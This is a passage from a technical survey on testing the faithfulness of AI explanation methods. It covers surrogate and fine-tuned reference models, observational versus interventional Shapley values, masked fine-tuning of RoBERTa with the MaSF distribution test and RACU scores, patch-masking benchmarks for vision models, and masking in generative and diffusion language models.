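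Exact duplicates are rare, but partial redundancy is common. Photographs must be highly redundant for the CIFAR-100 copy to have kept its accuracy with a tenth of the pixels missing. Shortcuts in the training data are more worrying. In the training photographs of wolves and huskies, for example, the snow and the animal both predicted the label. A copy fine-tuned on those photographs, with masks that sometimes hid the snow, would learn to use the animal as well. Removing the snow would then have little effect on its predictions, so the map that revealed the original model's reliance on snow would get a poor Fid+.

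Zheng and colleagues' experiments with noisy maps can't detect this problem, because adding noise also worsens a map that marks B. An experimenter could test for it by setting a trained network's input weights for one sensor to zero, which ensures that the network ignores that sensor, and then fine-tuning a copy. Fine-tuning can restore those weights. If removing the sensor lowers the copy's accuracy, the copy has learned to use a sensor that the original ignores.

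In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) give conditions under which the original model and its surrogate share an explanation. Some of them also worked on F-Fidelity, but here they use the surrogate to produce explanations instead of scoring them. Many graph explainers search for important edges by giving each edge a weight between 0 and 1, although the original network was trained only on whole edges. Chen, Ni and colleagues train a surrogate on graphs with such weights.

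They prove that, on a task with two classes, the original and the surrogate share an explanation if both are close to the best achievable accuracy, exactly one small part of each graph nearly determines the label, and adding edges to that part doesn't change the explanation. The sensor example breaks the uniqueness condition, since A alone and B alone each determine the label. The accuracy condition can also fail. On CIFAR-100, the original vision transformer is 23 points less accurate than the ResNet, so it is far from the best achievable accuracy. The theorem also doesn't cover CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

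Chen, Ni and colleagues report that their surrogate also preserved the original model's predictions and explanations in experiments. However, they train it on graphs that give higher weights to the edges chosen by an initial explainer. This may teach the surrogate to rely on those edges, in which case the training itself produces some of the agreement.

### Training on labels or on the original's outputs

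F-Fidelity fine-tunes the copy to predict the true labels. Like the evaluator EVAL-X, a copy trained this way on random masks would ideally learn the true probability of each label given the features that remain. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, write this as

$$g(x_S) = p(Y \mid X_S = x_S),$$

where $x_S$ stands for the remaining features and $g$ for the trained model. *Knockout* (2024) uses the same result to build a single classifier that can handle any combination of missing inputs.

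The original model $f$ doesn't appear in this formula. The copy starts from the original's weights, but it depends on them only to the extent that training stops before reaching the optimum.

The alternative is to show the copy a masked input and train it to reproduce the original's output on the intact one. Covert and colleagues show that the best possible model is then

$$g(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

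the average of the original's outputs over all inputs that share the remaining features. The masks can stay the same, and only the training target changes.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained surrogates this way in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. One of their datasets, which records whether people had used each of ten drugs, is small enough for the average to be computed exactly. Their surrogate predicted the original model's output with a mean squared error of 0.0441, close to the 0.0436 of the exact average, which also has some error because the remaining features don't fully determine the output. Filling in the missing answers from randomly chosen people gave an error of 0.0634.

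The choice of target matters most when the original makes mistakes. Suppose sensor A is now right for 80% of machines and sensor B for 95%, with independent errors, and the original still reads only A. A copy trained on labels learns to rely on B. The table shows how many points each score falls when one sensor is removed, assuming both copies reach their optimum.

| Reference model | Scored against | Remove A | Remove B |
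|---|---|---|---|
| Original | true labels | 30 | 0 |
| Copy trained on labels | true labels | 0 | 15 |
| Copy trained on the original's outputs | true labels | −15 | 0 |
| Copy trained on the original's outputs | original's predictions | 23 | 0 |

The copy trained on labels ranks B first, even though the original uses only A, because training on labels corrected the original's poor choice of sensor. The copy trained on the original's outputs ranks A first, but only if the experimenter also scores it against the original's predictions. When A is missing, this copy predicts A's reading from B's, which matches A's 77% of the time. Those predictions agree with the true label more often than A does, so scoring against true labels would give A a negative Fid+.

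This may be relevant to the Boiler CNN, whose copy is four points more accurate than the original on intact inputs. With only 400 samples, fine-tuning may simply have reduced overfitting. Either way, a copy that corrects the original's mistakes is a poor guide to what caused them. A reference model should reproduce the original faithfully, including its flaws. Burger notes that the simple surrogates used in LIME-style explanations can do this.

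Matching outputs still doesn't solve the case in which both sensors are always right. The original's output is then simply A's reading, and for a faulty machine with A missing, the surrogate learns

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid B=1] = P(A=1 \mid B=1) = 1.$$

The fine-tuned model can get the right answer from either of the two sensors, so removing one doesn't reduce its accuracy. The original model's outputs on intact inputs don't show which sensor it uses, so a surrogate can't learn this from them.

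### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers have argued over whether it is a mistake to treat the fine-tuned model and the original as the same when computing Shapley values, which require a model's output for every combination of missing features. *Interventional* values fill in the missing features from other inputs, regardless of the known features. *Observational* values average the output only over inputs consistent with the known features, and a surrogate trained on the original's outputs learns this average.

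In the example with two perfect sensors, the model outputs 1 for a faulty machine, compared with its average output of 0.5. Interventional values assign the whole difference of 0.5 to sensor A and nothing to sensor B. Observational values assign 0.25 to each sensor.

Frye and colleagues defend observational values by pointing out that many different formulas can give identical outputs on all real data. Here, a model that uses A, one that uses B and one that averages them would give the same output for every machine that occurs. On this view, an explanation that distinguishes these models describes how the model is written rather than what it does. Interventional values distinguish them only by testing impossible machines, such as one where A is 1 and B is 0, and a complex model's output on such inputs can be almost anything.

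Frye and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which the right answer was known. Each point had 20 features, and in the outliers the first five disagreed with the other fifteen. A detector found the outliers with 100% accuracy. The researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features got the five largest values. Interventional explanations were wrong about a quarter of the time when the data had little noise and two-thirds of the time when it had the most. Observational explanations were wrong far less often.

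Their other main example is hidden bias. They trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for changing its output when the recorded sex was switched. The fine-tuned network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the observational values stayed similar. An auditor who relied on the interventional value would conclude that the bias was gone, although the predictions had barely changed.

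But Frye and colleagues also prove that as a model approaches the true probabilities, the observational quantity $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ approaches $p(y \mid x_S)$, which doesn't depend on the model. They confirmed this on the drug data by training a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 combinations of features. The Shapley values computed from the accuracy of all these forests agreed with the observational values for one fixed forest. They present this as a strength, since it shows which features predict the label. It is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know what one particular forest relies on, because every sufficiently good model gets the same explanation.

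Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational feature attributions depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, so the explanation should be true to the bank's model. Using data from the lending site LendingClub, they trained a model to predict defaults. They then replaced up to ten of each applicant's feature values with the average values for those features, starting with the highest-ranked features. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much more than following the observational one. The test partly favors the interventional ranking by design, because it measures the same kind of response that interventional values are calculated from, but the applicant also cares about that response.

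A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success uses a model only as a tool for understanding the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones, because they also assigned importance to genes that the Lasso had left out but that were correlated with genes it used.

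The same property can produce a false account of a model. In another experiment, they trained a linear model to predict mortality from four features, leaving out body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to be explained, it still received a nonzero observational value. This could help an auditor find hidden proxies for a sensitive attribute, but it would mislead anyone asking what the model computed.

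A variant of the gene experiment closely resembles fine-tuning on masked inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which also penalizes squared weights and so spreads weight across correlated genes. Even interventional values then recovered more of the true genes. In the linear sensor model, random masking adds the same kind of squared-weight penalty, $p(1-p)(w_A^2+w_B^2)$. Judging an explanation of the original model with a fine-tuned copy is therefore a little like judging an explanation of the Lasso with an Elastic Net. That makes sense for finding out which genes matter, but not for finding out which ones the Lasso used.

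Zheng and colleagues don't clearly choose a side. They define a good explainer as one that minimizes the distance between $P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(Y \mid X \odot M)$, the distributions of the label given the whole input and given only the explanation. They take these probabilities from the data, so the explanations "A" and "B" are equally good by this definition. But they also reject human annotations as a standard because these may not reflect how the model makes decisions, and only "A" is right by that criterion.

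Chen, Janizek and colleagues consider being true to the model the best choice for most uses of explainable AI. That also fits the usual meaning of faithfulness better. But testing the original model doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful to it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* describes maps built to get high insertion scores from unchanged networks. For each image, the experimenters found the internal channels that supported the original prediction and disabled enough of them to halve the model's confidence. The maps still kept about 80% of their insertion scores, so the network had mostly used other channels to reach the same output from the partly restored images. Fine-tuning changes the computation further.

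### Which comparisons should count?

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to tell which parts of this dispute better measurement could settle. They argue that faithfulness requires an explanation's claim about the model to be accurate, but doesn't determine what the claim is, which altered inputs should test it, or how to combine the results. They call these choices the *specification* and distinguish them from errors in measuring an agreed quantity.

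Their framework leaves out ROAR because it changes the model, and F-Fidelity as published falls outside it for the same reason.

A surrogate trained on the original's outputs can be interpreted differently. If it were perfect, its probability version of Fid+ would be

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

where $S$ contains the features outside the explanation. Every output in this formula comes from the original model on a realistic input. The surrogate is only a fast way to estimate the average, and the test compares the input with other real inputs that share the remaining features, instead of with a copy that has holes in it. A copy trained on labels has no such interpretation, because the quantity it estimates doesn't involve the original.

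With a surrogate of this kind, the gap between its output and the exact average is measurement error, which better training can reduce. More training can't settle whether that average is the right comparison, because that depends on the question being asked. An engineer can use the average to learn what information about the machine the model's output reflects, but needs the original model's response with sensor A switched off to learn what will happen if A fails.

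The setting sometimes determines whether a surrogate's verdict is enough. The official interpretation of the US rules on credit denials, which Shanklin and colleagues use as their case study, requires the stated reasons to "relate only to those factors actually scored". A reason that merely correlates with a scored factor could pass a surrogate's test, as happened with observational values and body mass index, so passing isn't enough to show that a notice complies. A lender could remove the mismatch by deploying the fine-tuned model, so that the test examines the model that made the decision.

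## Can the deployed model itself be trained to accept masked inputs?

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) propose fine-tuning text classifiers on masked inputs before deployment. They call a model prepared this way for removal tests a *faithfulness measurable model*.

### Masking at every rate

The proposal builds on RoBERTa, which already knows the mask token from pretraining. But pretraining masks only about 15% of the tokens (words or parts of words), while a removal test can mask all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning can also make the model forget what the mask token means. *Masked fine-tuning* changes the last stage of training:

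1. Leave half of each training batch intact.
2. For each text in the other half, draw a masking rate *r* between 0% and 100%, with every rate equally likely.
3. Replace each token in that text with the mask token with probability *r*.
4. Train on both halves together, with the true labels as the target.
5. Check performance on two copies of the validation data, one intact and one masked in the same way, and keep the weights from the best pass through the data.

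Drawing the rate first makes a large difference to the masks. In a text of $T$ tokens, the chance that exactly $k$ are missing is

$$\int_0^1 \binom{T}{k} r^k (1-r)^{T-k}\,dr = \frac{1}{T+1},$$

so every number of missing tokens is equally likely. For a 20-token sentence, 18 or more are missing in 14% of the masked copies. With EVAL-X's fair coin flips, the figure would be 0.02%. F-Fidelity's default cap of 10% allows only two missing tokens, whereas a model with masked fine-tuning has practised on inputs as small as a short explanation alone.

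Madsen, Reddy and Chandar compared this recipe with two alternatives on 16 text datasets. When every token is masked, only the length of the text remains, and a model should still do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse. Masking every training text fixed this but lowered performance on intact texts and often made training unstable. Masking half of each batch also fixed it, without lowering average performance on intact texts.

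That average leaves out runs that failed to converge. With the larger of two RoBERTa models, masked fine-tuning was unstable in up to three of five runs on two sets of artificial stories with questions. It also needed roughly twice as many passes through the data. Better training settings might fix the instability, since the experimenters used RoBERTa's standard ones throughout.

### Testing whether the explainer's masks are familiar

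Training covers every number of missing tokens, but it chooses their positions at random. An explainer might mask all the emotional words in a review and leave the rest, a pattern that random masking almost never produces in a long text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar therefore check the masks that each explainer actually produces. They use MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), a statistical test from computer vision that compares a model's internal activity on new inputs with its activity on familiar ones:

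1. Mask the validation texts at random, as in training, and run the model on them. For each dimension of each layer, record the largest value over all the tokens in a text.
2. Do the same for a test text with the explainer's mask. For each dimension, find the share $F$ of validation texts with a smaller value, and take the lower of $F$ and $1-F$ as a p-value. A p-value near zero means that the new value is unusually high or low.
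3. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method. With $N$ p-values sorted from lowest to highest, this gives $\min_i \, N p_{(i)}/i$.
4. Combine the layers by Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of their p-values and multiplies the sum by −2.
5. Combine the results for all the test texts by Simes's method. A final p-value below 0.05 means that the masked test set is out of distribution.

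After steps 3 and 4, the experimenter compares each combined value with those of the validation texts to turn it back into a p-value.

Simes's method accounts for some dimensions looking extreme by chance. If one dimension in 1,000 has a p-value of 0.001, the combined value is 1,000 × 0.001 / 1 = 1, which is unremarkable. If 100 dimensions have that p-value, the combined value is 1,000 × 0.001 / 100 = 0.01.

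Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently, whichever explainer determined the masks. They failed in a few cases at 100% masking, which Madsen, Reddy and Chandar attribute to the small number of fully masked texts in the validation data.

Passing the MaSF test does not prove that masked texts are no different from the validation texts, since a statistical test can miss a real difference. The test would also be stricter if it compared each masked text only with validation texts masked at the same rate, rather than at every rate from 0% to 100%. A text with an odd pattern of masks at a rate of 10% could look unusual among other texts at 10% but ordinary across the full range. Still, no other method in this area has a comparable check. F-Fidelity would benefit from one because its test masks fall entirely inside or entirely outside the explanation.

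### Scoring an explainer

The experimenter masks a tenth of the tokens at a time and reruns the explainer after each round, as in Recursive ROAR, but never retrains the model.

Let $b_i$ be the model's performance when a share $x_i$ of the tokens is masked at random, and $p_i$ its performance when the explainer chooses them. The area between the curves is

$$\text{ACU} = \sum_{i=0}^{I-1} \tfrac{1}{2}(x_{i+1}-x_i)\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big].$$

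The relative score, RACU, divides this area by the area for an explainer that immediately brings performance down to its fully masked level $b_I$. Suppose random masking gives accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% when none, half and all of the tokens are masked, and an explainer's masks give 90%, 55% and 50%. The explainer's area is 7.5 points, and the largest normal area, from an immediate drop to 50%, is 20 points, so the relative score is 37.5%.

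Some explainers can get a relative score above 100%. A *signed* explainer separates words that support the correct label from words that count against it, while an *absolute* one ranks all words only by the size of their effect. In the review "Lovely to look at, but the story is dull", a signed explainer masks "dull" first and leaves "lovely", which pushes the model towards the wrong label. If accuracy at the halfway point fell to 20%, below the 50% accuracy on an empty text, the relative score would be 125%. Signed and absolute explainers therefore need separate comparisons.

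The table gives relative scores for the smaller RoBERTa model on SST2 (short film-review sentences), IMDB (full-length film reviews), and hospital records used to detect anaemia. *Leave-one-out* masks each token in turn and records the change in the output. *Beam search* searches for the masking order that lowers performance most.

| Explainer | SST2 | IMDB | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (absolute) | 40.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 |
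| Integrated Gradients (absolute) | 45.3 | 35.4 | 52.1 |
| Leave-one-out (absolute) | 54.9 | 39.8 | 49.2 |
| Integrated Gradients (signed) | 105.6 | 77.3 | 161.8 |
| Leave-one-out (signed) | 171.3 | 130.7 | 165.2 |
| Beam search (signed) | 187.3 | not run | not run |

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar conclude that explainers that use masking are consistently the most faithful. That fits the signed results in the table, but not the absolute ones. Leave-one-out is the best absolute explainer on SST2, but plain gradients beat it on both sets of long texts. Redundancy may be the reason, since leave-one-out gives low scores to words in a long review when other words carry the same evidence.

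Leave-one-out is also slow on long texts because it runs the model once for every token. On IMDB, it took 25 hours for a single trained model, compared with about half an hour for gradients. Beam search wasn't feasible on that dataset.

### Do explainers that use masking have an unfair advantage?

Masked fine-tuning legitimately helps leave-one-out and LIME, because both rely on the model's outputs for masked inputs, and those outputs are more meaningful once the model has learned to handle masks. But the test also measures importance by masking, so it rewards the same quantity that leave-one-out calculates. Beam search optimizes the score directly, so its 187.3 on SST2 shows roughly how high a score can go but isn't independent evidence that its explanations are right.

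Although beam search optimizes the score, it can miss the best ordering because it keeps only ten partial orderings at a time. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, signed leave-one-out scored 323.1 and beam search 261.4.

Whether this circularity matters depends on what the explanation is supposed to mean. If "important" means that the prediction depends on having the word, leave-one-out measures the right thing and its score is justified. Finding out how the network combined the words internally requires other evidence.

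### Are the explanations better than under Recursive ROAR?

Scores are mostly higher than those Madsen, Meade and colleagues reported for Recursive ROAR. On SST2, gradients score 40.4 compared with 26.1, and absolute Integrated Gradients scores 45.3 compared with 32.9. On IMDB, the Integrated Gradients scores are nearly the same, at 35.4 and 35.1.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar call the comparison imperfect. Both experiments use RoBERTa, but the models are trained differently. Information leakage in Recursive ROAR can also lower an explainer's score. A higher score on the test without retraining could therefore mean that masked fine-tuning made the explanations more faithful, or only that this test doesn't underestimate their faithfulness as Recursive ROAR can.

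The natural control would score the same explainers on a RoBERTa model fine-tuned without masking. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar left it out because masked inputs are out of distribution for that model, which makes its scores invalid. Their claim that masked fine-tuning improves explanations is plausible for explainers that use masking, but the experiments don't establish it for gradient-based ones.

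### What changes when the tested model is the one in use

In the earlier example of two sensors with identical readings, the original model used only sensor A and the fine-tuned copy used both. If the factory deploys the fine-tuned copy instead, the model that makes the decisions uses both sensors. Masking A alone changes nothing. A faithful explainer then marks B, and accuracy collapses when B is masked too. An explainer that marks an irrelevant third sensor first delays the collapse and gets a lower score.

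Training the deployed model to accept masked inputs only works if the developers plan for it. A model already in use without masked training can't be audited this way, because fine-tuning it now would produce a different model from the one that made the past decisions. Outside auditors usually can't fine-tune the model either. Sridhar and colleagues point out that many models are available only through a provider's interface, which is one reason they correct outputs instead.

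Developers also have to accept a model partly shaped by the faithfulness test. As with Counterfactual Training, training with most words masked may lead the model to rely on more words. That could make it more robust, but could also make its explanations longer and harder to use. The experiments on 16 datasets don't settle this, because they measure performance and faithfulness but not how many words people would need to read.

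All the results come from two sizes of RoBERTa on classification tasks. The method uses a mask token that the model was already trained on during pretraining, and most generative language models have no such token.

### A narrower version for images

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, keep the set of possible masks small enough to use exactly the same masks in training and testing. They divide each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and fine-tune the network with one random patch blacked out in half of the training images. They then test the network by blacking out each patch in turn and measuring how far the score for the correct class falls. They grade an explainer by the Spearman correlation between its ranking of the patches and the ranking of these drops, averaged over the images.

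Each photograph has only 17 versions, one intact and 16 with a patch missing. The network trains on all 17 kinds, so no explainer can produce a mask that the network hasn't trained on. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning, on intact photographs and on photographs missing whichever patch lowers accuracy most when removed.

| Network | Intact: before | after | Worst patch missing: before | after |
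|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.12 | 76.92 | 41.94 | 53.97 |
| VGG-16 | 71.59 | 72.07 | 36.39 | 46.31 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.43 | 82.74 | 57.92 | 64.55 |

Hesse and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned networks are as suitable for practical use as the originals, so a developer could deploy one. They found that the probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50, and by 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For GradCAM maps, the corresponding differences were 0.047 and 0.193. These results are better evidence of similarity than a few matching heat maps, but comparing against a second ResNet-50 trained from another random start would be a stricter test than comparing against a different architecture.

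Fine-tuning moderately changed the ranking of explainers. The rankings with and without fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.89, but versions of GradCAM did best on the unadapted network, while Integrated Gradients did best among general-purpose explainers on the fine-tuned one. Integrated Gradients still scored only 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Removing one patch at a time makes patches with redundant evidence look unimportant. The test also can't show whether an explanation is sufficient by itself. A finer grid of 64 patches lowered most explainers' scores to between 0 and 0.06, too close together to be useful.

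### Generative language models

Most chat models are *autoregressive*, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. Their training normally includes no token that stands for missing text, so experimenters have to choose a substitute. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests explanations of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models by replacing sentences in the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens. Those tokens normally mark where a text stops, so a row of them in the middle of a prompt is unlikely to be neutral.

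Huang and Chan use a softer form of masking on such models, which addresses a different source of unfairness. In soft masking, a token's attribution score sets its chance of staying in the input, so an explainer whose scores average 0.7 would keep 70% of the tokens, while one with the same ranking but an average of 0.3 would keep 30%. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every explainer keeps the same expected share. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't train the model to interpret missing tokens.

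Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest adding random mask tokens to an autoregressive model's training inputs while still training it to predict the next token. For models that follow instructions, they suggest stating in the prompt that some of the text may be redacted, which needs no extra training. They tested neither option in these experiments.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) moves the masking from fine-tuning to pretraining. It defines a faithful attribution by two conditions. *Agreement* means that the attribution predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone alters the input. *Validity* means that the model was trained on that kind of alteration, so a removal test is valid only if training included masked contexts.

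Steerling-8B is a *diffusion language model*, trained to reconstruct texts in which a random share of the tokens is masked. It therefore meets the validity condition without a separate stage of training. Its training also uses a new masking rate for each block of neighbouring tokens, so a nearly intact block can appear beside one that is almost fully masked. This should make the model more familiar with clustered gaps than a single rate for the whole text would.

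Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking on performance, because Steerling-8B also has an extra layer that routes predictions through human-readable concepts and was trained on different data.

Training on masks doesn't guarantee that they are neutral. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports that extra mask tokens make LLaDA, another diffusion language model, perform worse. Further fine-tuning made the instruction-following version more robust to them, but slightly lowered its performance.

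Steerling-8B was trained with either a mask or a whole word at each position, never a blend of the two. Its developers explain its outputs using Integrated Gradients along a straight line from the mask token's internal vector to the actual word's vector. They describe the points on that line as states the model trained on, but only the endpoints occurred in training. Masking one whole token at a time, as in the paper's own definition of input attribution, would avoid the problem.

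The agreement condition still needs to be tested. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues measure how well the model detects and uses concepts, but none of their four interpretability metrics covers the attribution of outputs to input tokens. A direct test would be to mask the prompt tokens that Integrated Gradients ranks highest and compare the effect with that of random masking. Steerling-8B could be tested this way without further training.
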